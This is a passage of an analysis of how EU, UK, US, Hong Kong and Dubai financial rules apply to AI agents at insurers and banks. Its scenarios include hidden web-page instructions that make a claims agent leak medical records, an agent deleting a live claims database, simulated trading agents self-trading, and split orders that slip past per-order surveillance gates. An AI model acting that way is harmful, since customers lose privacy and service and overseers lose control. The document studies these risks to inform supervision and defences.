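The attack on the insurer is an ICT-related incident. The insurer didn't plan it, its systems failed to resist it, and confidential data reached someone who had no right to see it. BaFin includes nearly the same attack, in which a web page hides instructions to a language model, among the relevant ICT risks. The event also fits DORA's definition of a cyber-attack, which includes attempts to make unauthorised use of an asset. The asset here is the agent, which the attacker used without permission even though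 nobody stole a password.

The insurer would probably have to report it as well. The criteria for a major incident are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets detailed rules under DORA. An incident that affects critical services is major if an attacker gains unauthorised access to the firm's systems and that access may lead to data losses. The hidden instructions arguably gave the attacker such access. Without it, the incident would have to meet at least two of the general thresholds. The leak of medical records would very likely meet the threshold for data losses, because it would harm the insurer's ability to meet regulatory requirements, and media coverage would be enough to meet a second.

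DORA's controls fit less well. Access limits help, but a claims agent needs many customers' records to do its job. Ordinary security software scans for harmful code, but this attack consists of a sentence. BaFin suggests logging requests to the model, finding out which instructions cause which effects, and having a person review security-critical answers. These measures may not work well enough, but a new legal category would have to rely on the same defences.

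### An agent that deletes a production database

The insurer's IT department asks another agent to free up storage. The agent mistakes the live claims database for an old copy and deletes it. Customers can't file claims for five hours.

The data and the service both became unavailable, so this is an ordinary incident. The agent's permission to delete databases doesn't change that, because the European Commission's test for availability is only whether the data became inaccessible or unusable, temporarily or permanently. The agent may have planned the deletion, but DORA's test is whether the firm planned it, and the insurer did not.

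The incident would probably also be major. To count as major, it must meet two thresholds because no attacker was involved. An important service was down for more than two hours, which meets one, and the loss of the claims data probably harmed the insurer's business enough to meet the other.

DORA's recovery rules are well suited to an agent that might destroy data. Firms must keep backups, test them periodically, and restore data on systems that are physically and logically separate from the original ones. If the agent can access only the original system, it can't destroy both copies. Firms must also assess, test and approve changes to their systems. This may be awkward if an agent makes hundreds of small changes an hour, because a firm will be tempted to approve them in bulk.

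A tired employee or a faulty script could have caused the same loss as the agent, and DORA's definitions apply in the same way to all three.

### An agent that makes wrong payments while every system works

Now suppose the claims agent handles 20,000 claims a day and wrongly pays 0.5% of them. The average wrong payment is €400. (All these numbers are invented.)

20,000 × 0.5% = 100 wrong payments a day

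100 × €400 = €40,000 a day

The servers are running and the claims arrive as customers wrote them. No attacker is involved, and the agent stays within its permissions. But it misjudges some claims, for example by misreading an exclusion for water damage. If nobody notices for a year, the insurer loses €14.6 million.

Assuming this is an ICT-related incident that affects critical services, it must meet at least two of the general thresholds to count as major, because nobody broke into the insurer's systems. If the insurer operates in one country and the press hasn't heard of the problem, the thresholds apply roughly as follows.

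| Threshold | The claims agent | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of daily transactions affected | 0.5% | No |
| More than 10% of the service's clients affected, or more than 100,000 | About 100 a day, who received too much money | No |
| Incident lasts more than 24 hours | It continues until somebody corrects the agent | Yes, from the second day |
| Costs and losses above €100,000 | €120,000 after three days | Perhaps |
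| Impact in at least two EU countries | One country | No |
| Damage to reputation, such as media coverage | None yet | No |
| Loss of data availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality, with serious consequences | The agent recorded wrong decisions that it had permission to record | Probably not |

It is unclear whether claims that an insurer paid by mistake count towards the cost threshold. The European Commission's list of costs that count includes stolen funds, extra staff costs and compensation to customers, but it doesn't mention these overpayments. If they count, the insurer passes two thresholds on the third day and the incident is major. Recovering the money wouldn't change this, because firms must ignore recoveries when they add up their losses. If the overpayments don't count, the insurer might pass the cost threshold only after it hires people to recheck old claims.

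A loss split across several small incidents would still have to be reported. Firms must check every month for recurring incidents. Incidents with the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria.

But these rules apply only to events that are already incidents. The thresholds separate major incidents from minor ones, so a loss, however large, can't make an event an incident. Under the narrower reading of DORA, the wrong payments aren't an incident. The data remained available, authentic and confidential. For data integrity, the Commission asks whether a "non-authorised modification" made the data inaccurate or incomplete. The agent entered inaccurate decisions in the claims records, but it was authorised to enter decisions.

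The insurer might never have to report the €14.6 million under DORA, but it would have to report an outage that cost it almost nothing. Suppose the claims service goes down for three hours, delaying 2,500 of the day's 20,000 claims. Because the outage lasts longer than two hours and affects 12.5% of daily transactions, the insurer must report it even if it pays every claim that evening.

The result could also be different at a bank, because DORA has an additional class of payment-related incidents for banks and payment firms. These incidents count "whether ICT-related or not". If a bank's agent sent 100 customer payments a day to the wrong accounts, the bank could have an incident even if the security of its systems wasn't compromised. Whether the incident was major would depend on the normal thresholds. This class doesn't apply to insurers, and it probably doesn't cover a bank's payments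 to its own suppliers, since those aren't a service the bank provides. So EU lawmakers have already removed the security condition where they thought the harm justified it, but only for payment services.

DORA's duty to detect anomalies, or departures from normal behaviour, might not help much when an agent has made errors from the start. If an insurer's agent has wrongly paid 0.5% of claims since its first day, the insurer has no earlier, better record to compare it with. The insurer would find the errors more easily by having people recheck a random sample of claims. Conduct rules or model risk management might lead it to do this, but they are separate regulatory categories from ICT risk.

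One could also reasonably argue that a supervisor shouldn't want a report, since all claims departments make mistakes. If the insurer's staff used to pay 1% of claims wrongly, the agent has halved the losses. The insurer may also have measured the error rate beforehand and accepted it, which makes it hard to call the errors unplanned. The argument is much weaker if the insurer never measured the error rate, or if the rate rises from 0.5% to 5% after the supplier updates its model. DORA's change-management rules would at least require the insurer to test and approve that update, if the supplier announced it.

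### Whether DORA's wording on services is broad enough

A supervisor could reasonably argue that the wrong payments are an ICT-related incident. Under NIS2, security covers both data and the services "offered by, or accessible via" a system, and paying claims is one of those services. If a service has integrity only when it does what it should, an agent that pays invalid claims compromises the service's integrity, and therefore the system's security. The other condition for an incident is easier to meet, because any adverse impact on the firm's services is enough.

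Other passages support this reading. DORA's definition of digital operational resilience mentions the quality of financial services as well as their continuity. DORA also provides for continuity tests in which the quality of an important function falls to an unacceptable level. An introductory passage in the European Union's *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* lists system failures and human error alongside malicious acts, so an incident doesn't have to involve an attacker. BaFin advises firms to recognise incidents that come from AI systems, and it names "model errors" alongside data loss and performance problems.

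The main objection is that this reading has no clear limit. Nearly everything a financial firm does now relies on software. If any bad result from a working system were a security failure, a mispriced insurance policy or an unwise loan could count as an ICT-related incident whenever software produced it. Reports about ordinary business mistakes would then go to supervisory teams that specialise in cybersecurity and outages.

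BaFin's other remarks also point towards the narrower reading. It regards hallucinations as not directly ICT-relevant and finds no rules in DORA on data accuracy. A "model error" could just mean that a model crashes or returns corrupted output. But BaFin's interpretation isn't binding, and the Commission's test about unauthorised changes applies to the integrity of data and doesn't expressly cover the integrity of services.

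The narrower reading seems more natural, mainly because "security" is an odd word for making correct decisions, but the broader one is plausible enough that two careful insurers with the same agent and the same losses could disagree about whether to file a report. Until the EU authorities or a court settle the question, a supervisor can't infer from a lack of reports that agents are paying claims correctly.

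### Agents at many firms that react alike

Forty insurers and pension funds each let an AI agent manage their cash, and all the agents use the same underlying model. One afternoon, a false news report claims that a bank is running out of money. Within ten minutes, every agent withdraws its firm's €50 million deposit, and the bank loses €2 billion in deposits.

Each withdrawal was defensible, since a careful treasurer might also withdraw money from a bank that seems to be in trouble. No agent exceeded its permissions, and no system failed at any of the forty firms or at the bank. This is an interaction failure, much like the trading losses that spread between similar funds in August 2007. Even the broader reading of DORA hardly covers this case, because each firm received the service it wanted.

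DORA's concept of ICT concentration risk doesn't clearly cover the example, because it concerns suppliers that fail their customers. The risk arises when firms depend on a critical supplier so heavily that its "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall" could endanger them or the financial system. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier for other things. In the example, the supplier's model worked for all forty customers, and the trouble came from their acting on the same answer at the same time. A lawyer could perhaps call a shared blind spot a "shortfall", but an individual firm would struggle to find one because it can't see how other firms' agents behave.

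The supervisors are better placed. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and provide it on request, so the authorities could find out which firms buy from the same AI company. If that company is a designated critical supplier, supervisors can also examine it directly. The European Supervisory Authorities have asked such suppliers how they are managing the new risks from advanced AI, and plan to cover these risks in their 2027 examinations.

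Contracts are only a rough guide to whether firms' agents will behave alike. Two firms can get different reactions to a rumour from the same model if they give it different instructions, and models from competing companies may react alike because they learned from similar text. A supervisor would have to test several firms' agents on the same news to find out how similarly they react, but DORA's testing rules concentrate on whether a firm can withstand attacks and disruptions.

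DORA would work much better if the supplier had released a faulty update that made all forty agents misread their firms' bank balances. Each firm's agent would then have malfunctioned, and the firm could hold the supplier to its contract. Firms with major incidents would have to report them, and the authorities could compare the reports to find the common cause. After the false news report, there would probably be no ICT reports to compare, and the authorities would first hear of the problem from the bank that was losing its deposits.

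## Other existing categories that supervisors apply to AI agents

An insurer whose agent wrongly pays 100 claims a day may have nothing to report under DORA, because its systems are secure. But agents also fall under supervisors' rules on models, customer treatment and managers' personal responsibility, and the EU's AI Act explicitly covers a few financial uses. These rules deal with bad decisions more directly than ICT risk rules do, though each covers only some bad decisions.

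### Model risk

Model risk management involves checking whether a system gets things right. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with other US banking agencies in April 2026, describes checks to run before and after a bank starts using a model.

Before a bank launches a model, a validator examines its design, including the assumptions and the choice of data, and compares its outputs with what actually happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. After launch, the bank monitors the model and considers adjusting or rebuilding it if its errors pass a set threshold. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change.

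The guidance is for banks, but an insurer could use the same method to find its agent's wrong payments. If the agent wrongly pays 0.5% of claims and staff recheck a random sample of n claims, the chance that the sample contains no wrong payment is:

0.995ⁿ

For n = 598, this is about 5%. So if staff rechecked about 600 of one day's 20,000 claims, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment, assuming they recognise it. They would need a larger sample to estimate the error rate well.

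Under the guidance, banks should also consider "aggregate" risk, which arises when several models depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods. This comes closer than DORA to covering the problem of many agents reacting alike. However, a bank can assess only its own models, so it could find that five of its agents share a blind spot but not that forty other firms' agents share it too.

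The agencies excluded agents from this guidance in a footnote, where they added that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for such tools. The exclusion probably makes less difference than it seems, because the guidance is not enforceable even for ordinary models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

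Six months before the exclusion, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a US trade group, had urged regulators to clarify how their guidance on models and suppliers applies to AI. It wanted "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to existing policy, not an overhaul. After the exclusion, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) concluded that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about agents on their own.

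In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners. It suggests that banks adapt model risk principles to systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question, or run on a model that the supplier continuously updates. According to Morrison Foerster, it also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance.

### The assumption that a model stays the same

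These adaptations respond to the common objection that model risk management assumes a static, well-specified model. A traditional credit-scoring model, for example, takes a fixed list of facts about a borrower and returns a number. A validator can run it on thousands of past borrowers and see how well it predicted who repaid.

An agent chooses its own steps. To settle one claim, it might read the policy and pay. For another, it might search old e-mails, ask a repair shop for a quote and then reverse its initial decision. The validator can't list every possible sequence of steps in advance, and the supplier may change the underlying model after the tests. The US guidance says that good development generally starts with a clear statement of purpose. "Settle small claims" is a clear enough purpose, but a validator can learn little from it about what the agent will do.

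Testing the model alone can also make the agent look too safe. If an agent takes ten steps, and each has a 99% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Nearly one case in ten would contain a mistake, even though the model was right 99% of the time at each step. Real errors aren't independent, and agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Finding out requires testing the whole agent, with its tools and permissions, on complete cases.

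The objection is much stronger against validation before use than against monitoring afterwards. Staff who recheck finished claims don't need to know which route the agent took. But by then the insurer has paid, and recovering €400 from each of a hundred customers may cost more than the insurer gets back. Model risk management finds bad decisions but doesn't necessarily block them. It also isn't designed to keep out an attacker who hides instructions in a document, and ICT rules are stronger there.

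### The UK: customers and senior managers

The FCA set out its expectations for agents in November 2026 on the web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). The page addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises how the FCA applies three existing sets of rules to agents: the Consumer Duty, the responsibilities of senior managers, and authorisation, which is the FCA's permission to carry on a regulated activity.

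The UK's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, to give them the information they need and to support their financial objectives. If an insurer's agent wrongly refuses 100 valid claims a day, this duty is relevant even if every system is working. The insurer can't defend itself by saying that the agent stayed within its permissions, because the customers still weren't paid.

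The duty is much less useful when an agent wrongly pays 100 invalid claims. The insurer bears the loss, and the customers who received too much have little to complain about, though other customers may eventually pay higher premiums. The duty also doesn't help with an agent that pays a bank's suppliers, since no retail customer is involved.

The rules on senior managers cover who is responsible for an agent. UK financial firms must make named senior people responsible for parts of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can penalise the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA says the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the agent or bought it. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need, in real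 time and under stress.

This partly solves the problem of consequential choices that no person approved, because somebody is responsible for the area in which the agent made the choice. What counts as reasonable steps is less clear. A manager who tested an agent, capped its payments and had staff check samples may have taken every reasonable step. If the agent then causes harm that nobody foresaw, the firm may still be liable but the manager may not be.

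### Who needs permission to offer an agent

Most financial rules, including most of DORA, apply to firms that supervisors already regulate. The FCA's page also deals with companies that may not realise they need its permission.

Suppose a technology company offers a shopping assistant, and a customer asks it to buy a £900 sofa and spread the cost. If the assistant compares lenders and applies for a loan, the company may be doing credit broking, which is a regulated activity. Payment services and financial advice may also require authorisation. The FCA warns that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Some products may need authorisation at launch and others only after they change, so the FCA plans to keep assessing them. It can intervene against unauthorised services, but Parliament decides which activities are regulated, and the FCA can't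 extend the rules to a new kind of agent that falls just outside them.

Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability they would take on. Ordinary security checks can confirm that an agent logged in with the customer's genuine credentials, but not that the customer wanted it to borrow £5,000.

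The FCA has so far relied on existing frameworks to regulate AI, and early in 2026 it said that it did not plan extra regulations. In July, its Mills Review found that the current framework was a strong foundation, but that autonomous systems would put growing pressure on the Consumer Duty, the rules for senior managers and the boundary of regulation. The review recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The trade publication PYMNTS took a stronger view of the FCA's position in *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The November page mostly explains how existing rules apply, so that title describes where the FCA may be heading better than what it has done.

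O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported that in late November the FCA also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Clear limits help with a single agent, but the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers have little to do with harm that arises between firms. A manager at one bank, for example, can't take reasonable steps to control another bank's agent. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) had already noted that the speed at which agents act and interact magnifies risks to financial stability.

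### Hong Kong and Dubai

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, consulted on agents in November 2026 with its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*, which does not set rules. Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, stated the main principle at a conference on November 2: an agent can carry out tasks, but the financial institution keeps the regulatory responsibility and must answer for what the agent does (Now Finance, *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*, 2026).

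The HKMA starts from the same point as the FCA. It is also studying a more specific problem through Project SAGE, which examines uses such as shopping, corporate treasury and payments between machines. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026), the project looks at safeguards for an agent's identity and authority. For example, a bank that receives a payment instruction would want to know whose agent sent it and how much that agent may spend.

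Lai (2026) reported in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the HKMA's paper, but that smaller banks may find model governance difficult. They may have to rely on what the supplier tells them about an agent, whereas a large bank can assign a team of validators to it.

Kerry Thornhill, a master's student in Texas, responded to the paper in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026). Thornhill used a hypothetical loan application to propose a practical test of whether customers can challenge an agent's decision. ICT rules might require a bank to protect the record of a refusal, but they don't require the record to be useful to the refused customer.

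The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre, published *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on cyber resilience, with a research initiative that began in Cambridge. The paper states that it is research and does not set out DFSA policy or signal any requirement. Its analysis is useful, but it is not evidence of what Dubai will require.

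The paper focuses on the deployed system rather than the model, and covers what an agent can access, what authority it has and which critical operations it can affect. Two agents built on the same model could therefore present very different risks, for example if one drafts letters and the other releases payments.

It also distinguishes between controlling permitted actions and controlling intended outcomes. For example, the invoice agent's three payments were each permitted, but together they got around the bank's approval limit. Access controls, which are central to ICT security, check only whether each action is permitted.

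In a foreword, Bryan Zhang, a co-creator of the research initiative, warns that firms with different direct suppliers may still depend on the same models and infrastructure. Defensive actions that protect one institution can amplify disruption when many take them together. Zhang writes that nobody can fully assess these problems from the perspective of a single firm or jurisdiction, which is the perspective most existing categories take.

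### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, and its list includes only two that are specific to private finance:

- Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or giving them a credit score, except to detect financial fraud.
- Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The list of high-risk uses omits trading, lending to companies, paying suppliers, managing a firm's cash and settling claims on household insurance. It reflects a concern with people's access to important services more than with losses to firms or markets. An agent that can move €50 million of an insurer's deposits is therefore not high-risk, although one that mistakenly denies somebody a €2,000 loan may be.

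For the uses on the list, the Act covers much that the ICT risk category does not. The system's provider must manage risks to people's fundamental rights, use suitable data, and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The system must also be appropriately accurate, which DORA does not require of decisions. A bank that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

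The duties depend on what a system is intended to do, which can surprise companies that use general-purpose agents. A company may sell an agent for office work without mentioning credit. If a bank then uses the agent to score loan applicants, the bank can legally become the provider and take on the provider's much longer list of duties.

These duties don't yet apply, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026. The duties for the two financial uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices start on August 2, 2028. If an AI agent refuses someone a loan before the financial duties start, that person must rely on older laws, such as the EU's data protection law, which often gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision significantly affects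 them.

### One agent under several categories

An EU bank might use an agent to handle personal loans, letting it read applications, check credit records, decide how much to lend and pay out the money. The bank must list the agent in its ICT inventory under DORA. Its risk managers will probably list the agent as a model too, and from December 2027 the bank will need to manage it as a high-risk AI system. Different people may own these records, and each could assume that somebody else is watching the agent as a whole.

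The AI Act removes some of the duplication. For example, a bank can keep the agent's logs with the records that financial law already requires, and can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following existing rules on internal governance. But the categories still lead to quite different reports when something goes wrong:

| What happens | Who receives a specific report |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in a payslip makes the agent reveal other customers' data | The financial supervisor, if the incident is major under DORA, and the data protection authority |
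| The agent refuses more applicants of one ethnic origin than equally creditworthy applicants of another | From December 2027, the authority that enforces the AI Act, if this breaches laws that protect fundamental rights |
| The agent lends slightly too much to many people, and more of them default two years later | Probably nobody |
| Agents at 20 banks all stop lending in a town after the same news report | Probably nobody |

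The bank reports the data leak twice because it harms two things the law protects separately, the bank's systems and its customers' privacy. Reporting twice costs money, but both authorities learn about the leak. The discriminatory refusals might never count as an ICT-related incident, so a bank that looked only at DORA would miss them.

The excessive loans will eventually appear in the bank's figures for bad debts. Those figures don't normally show whether a person or an agent approved each loan, so a supervisor could easily blame the economy. Good model monitoring might reveal the problem earlier, but the bank would normally deal with it internally. When the 20 banks stop lending, each may be making a cautious and lawful choice. The supervisor could see from lending statistics months later that lending had fallen, without knowing that agents caused it.

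It is also unclear which authority should lead. Under the AI Act, the national financial supervisor normally enforces the rules on high-risk AI that a bank uses directly in its financial services, but a country can choose another authority. The European Central Bank supervises the soundness of the euro area's largest banks, and a separate authority handles data protection. Each can investigate the part of the loan agent's behaviour that it oversees, but none is responsible for all of it. In the UK, both the FCA and the PRA supervise the largest banks.

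In the US, which agency leads supervision depends mainly on the bank's charter. The OCC's framework covers the banks it examines, while state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside a federal agency. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. Two banks that buy the same lending agent could therefore face different questions about it.

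In 2026, the federal banking agencies put agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, as *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a warning from the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee that policies making it harder for examiners to criticise banks could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Whichever category applies to an agent, an examiner who finds a problem with it must be able to make the bank fix it.

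## Where the comparison with trading algorithms holds and where it breaks

The record of trading algorithms is a good guide to AI agents only if agents share the features that made those algorithms dangerous and the features that made them controllable. Agents have most of the dangerous features but fewer of those that allowed control, because an agent outside a market can act in many places, and often nobody can undo what it did.

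Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, distinguishes agents from earlier programs by their scope. Earlier programs automated a narrow task such as placing orders, while an agent can handle every step from gathering information to acting on it. Gong expects most agents in the near term to work under human supervision and within set limits.

### Delegated authority

For both Knight's router and the invoice agent, somebody at the firm decided in advance what the program could do, and nobody approved its individual actions. Knight's losses showed why a firm needs limits outside the program.

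Most designers of trading agents built on language models don't seem to have taken this into account. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated 15 published designs and examined the code of the seven that had released it. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer, and no released code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The US Market Access Rule and the EU's RTS 6 already require hard limits or a kill switch for conventional algorithms, so they conclude that these designs fall below the existing standard.

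The ratings cover research papers and prototypes. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, and a firm that connected one to a live account would be subject to the broker's own checks. But supervisors should be wary of an agent's documentation. The paper on one design, QuantAgent, describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the benefits and drawbacks of outside limits. They ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Each model had a lawful task, either to buy a set quantity cheaply or to act as a market maker. The researchers used surveillance rules to detect patterns such as spoofing, and in some sessions a "gate" also checked every order before it reached the market.

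All the alerts were for self-trades, in which a model's new order matched one of its own earlier orders. Without a gate, Sonnet self-traded in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, but the same reminder made Haiku trade less without any detectable benefit. The gates reduced self-trades to zero because they rejected any order that would cause one. That result is therefore little evidence of how well the models would behave without a gate, and no evidence of whether they complied with the law as a whole.

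The stricter gate also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly because it limited how many prices Sonnet could quote at once. A supervisor who adds limits to agents should expect some similar loss of useful activity.

### Speed beyond human review

Nobody can read a thousand orders a second or properly review 20,000 claims a day. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that people cannot effectively oversee AI working at machine speed, and that competition rewards firms that stop trying. Seers (2026) reported that Breeden called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action.

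Yet agents based on language models are slow by trading standards. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, and found that its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision. Conventional algorithms typically react in less than a tenth of a second. Such an agent can decide faster than a committee but too slowly to respond to a sudden crash, so its emergency stop has to be a simple rule that works without the model.

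Outside markets, delaying an agent's actions often does little harm, which makes it safer to handle its risks under existing regulatory categories. A market maker could not stay in business if it waited an hour before each trade. An insurer, however, can hold the claims its agent approves until the evening, compare the total with a normal day's, have staff check a sample, and then release the money. Existing rules on internal controls can accommodate this without a new category.

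A bank run is an exception, because the last to withdraw may lose their money. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, since each AI system will try to get out first. They also expect AI to smooth out small shocks. Supervisors could then see years of calm markets and wrongly conclude that AI had made the financial system safer.

### Correlated behaviour

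Wang and Saxena also measured what happens when many agents react alike. They first asked three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) what to do with 300 shares in a company. Some prompts included an unsourced headline reporting that the company was under investigation over its accounts. When the headline was included, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

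The researchers then put up to 800 simulated agents that decided in the same way into a market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The researchers counted a price drop of at least 5% as a flash crash. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. That rose to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300.

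Timing mattered more than the number of shares. In the same market, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. A group of 400 agents together held the same number, but after the headline they sold within about four minutes and the price fell by 9.6%.

The researchers also simulated a crash like that of 2010, which started outside the agents, and tried several controls:

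| 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions | Average deepest fall after the fake headline | Average deepest fall in the outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Position cap, and a halt for any agent that has lost 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on agents' new orders after a sharp fall in price | 1.1% | 9.2% |
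| US exchanges' price bands only | 8.2% | 12.9% |

The price bands did not pause trading after the headline in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets the band fell along with the market. A safeguard that regulators designed after 2010 could therefore fail to pause trading during a crash that unfolds at a slightly different pace.

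The freeze worked best, and a broker could run it because it needs only prices. But neither the Market Access Rule nor RTS 6 expressly requires an automatic freeze, and a broker's ordinary checks would probably let each 300-share order through. Bringing agents under these rules would subject them to the existing controls, but wouldn't necessarily add the freeze that stopped these crashes.

An ordinary stop-loss, which sells a position once it has lost 3%, also did harm. When the researchers used it in place of the halt, 400 of 450 shocks turned into a fall of more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. A stop-loss is sensible for one investor, so a supervisor who examined firms one at a time might well recommend it to all of them.

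These numbers come from a simple market with one share and a fixed true value. The result also depends on the agents acting on similar cycles. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The experiment is good evidence that correlated selling can get past existing safeguards, but weak evidence about how many agents this would take in a real market. The Bank of England is running its own simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

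### Dependence on shared suppliers

Trading firms also shared exchanges, data feeds and software vendors, but many wrote their own strategies. The funds that lost money together in August 2007 had each built similar positions on their own. AI agents at different firms can be alike from the start because they run on the same model. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that the most advanced models cost so much to develop that most firms will have to buy from a few vendors.

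Having firms use different models may help less than supervisors hope. When Wang and Saxena mixed all three models equally, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs. The mixture helped more in the outside crash, reducing the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because falling prices alone didn't lead Luna to sell. The models also reacted differently to some real hoaxes. When shown a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini usually sold, while Luna almost always held and asked for confirmation.

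A shared supplier can also become unavailable. FIN's *BoE suggests AI "kill switch" needed* (2026) reports that a US measure cut the UK off from the most advanced Claude models. If so, neither the British firms nor their supervisors controlled access to the models. ICT rules cover the loss of a supplier better than they cover a working model that leads all its customers to make the same mistake, so handling AI agents under existing rules is riskier when firms share a model.

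### One gateway or many tools

A trading program sends an exchange a few kinds of message, mainly new orders, changes and cancellations. Each order has price and quantity fields that a computer can compare with a limit, and every message passes through the broker's gateway. These features are a large part of why pre-trade controls work.

An AI agent may have an e-mail account, a web browser, a customer database and access to payments. Suppose a bank's purchasing agent writes to a supplier: "We accept your new terms for next year." The sentence could commit the bank to spending millions, but it contains no number to compare with a limit. A second AI system could check outgoing messages for promises, though it would also make mistakes.

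Agents that shop for people combine both kinds of action. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026) describes them as finding products, negotiating purchases and making payments. A payment limit applies at the last step, after the agent may already have agreed to a bad deal.

Still, payments are a control point. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, argues that card networks, banks and payment messaging systems could act as a kill switch by refusing an agent access. They already monitor and block transactions under money laundering and sanctions rules, and the post notes that such enforcement doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

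Wang and Saxena's comparison of seven fields supports this. They rated trading agents as high-risk on all six of their measures, which include how quickly harm occurs and whether it can be undone. Agents that make payments are still subject to transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks, which they can't bypass through persuasion. An agent that only pays bills may therefore be safer under existing rules than one that trades. Relying on existing rules is riskier for an agent that changes records or negotiates by e-mail, because there may be no equivalent of the gateway.

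A gateway also needs the right checks. In TradeGauntlet's simulated market, a gateway that checks each order separately can reject one order for 60 lots but accept six for 10 lots each. Nandi and colleagues also ran automated searches for ways around their surveillance rules and found patterns of split orders that raised no alert. A machine-learning detector caught all 2,400 episodes they tested, but it also flagged 15% of a large, lawful market maker's sessions.

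### Pausing, pricing and undoing

An exchange can pause trading. It also shows current prices, so a firm can quickly estimate its losses. Knight's staff saw large positions within minutes, even though they did not know the cause. An insurer whose agent misreads a clause about water damage has no such price, and may learn of the loss only when someone rereads the claims.

Exchanges can sometimes cancel trades too. After the flash crash of 2010, they cancelled the trades at prices 60% or more away from their earlier levels. But the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, which left Knight with most of its losses. Even so, most firms can do less to reverse an agent's actions. A bank can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may have spent it. Nobody can make a supplier forget an e-mail, or make a customer's medical records private again after an agent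 has disclosed them.

The protection is uneven even within financial markets. Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, warned at a central banking conference that AI could bring the speed and automation of liquid markets to markets where assets are harder to sell (Adrian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). Many of these markets have no central exchange, and buyers and sellers deal with each other directly. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well there.

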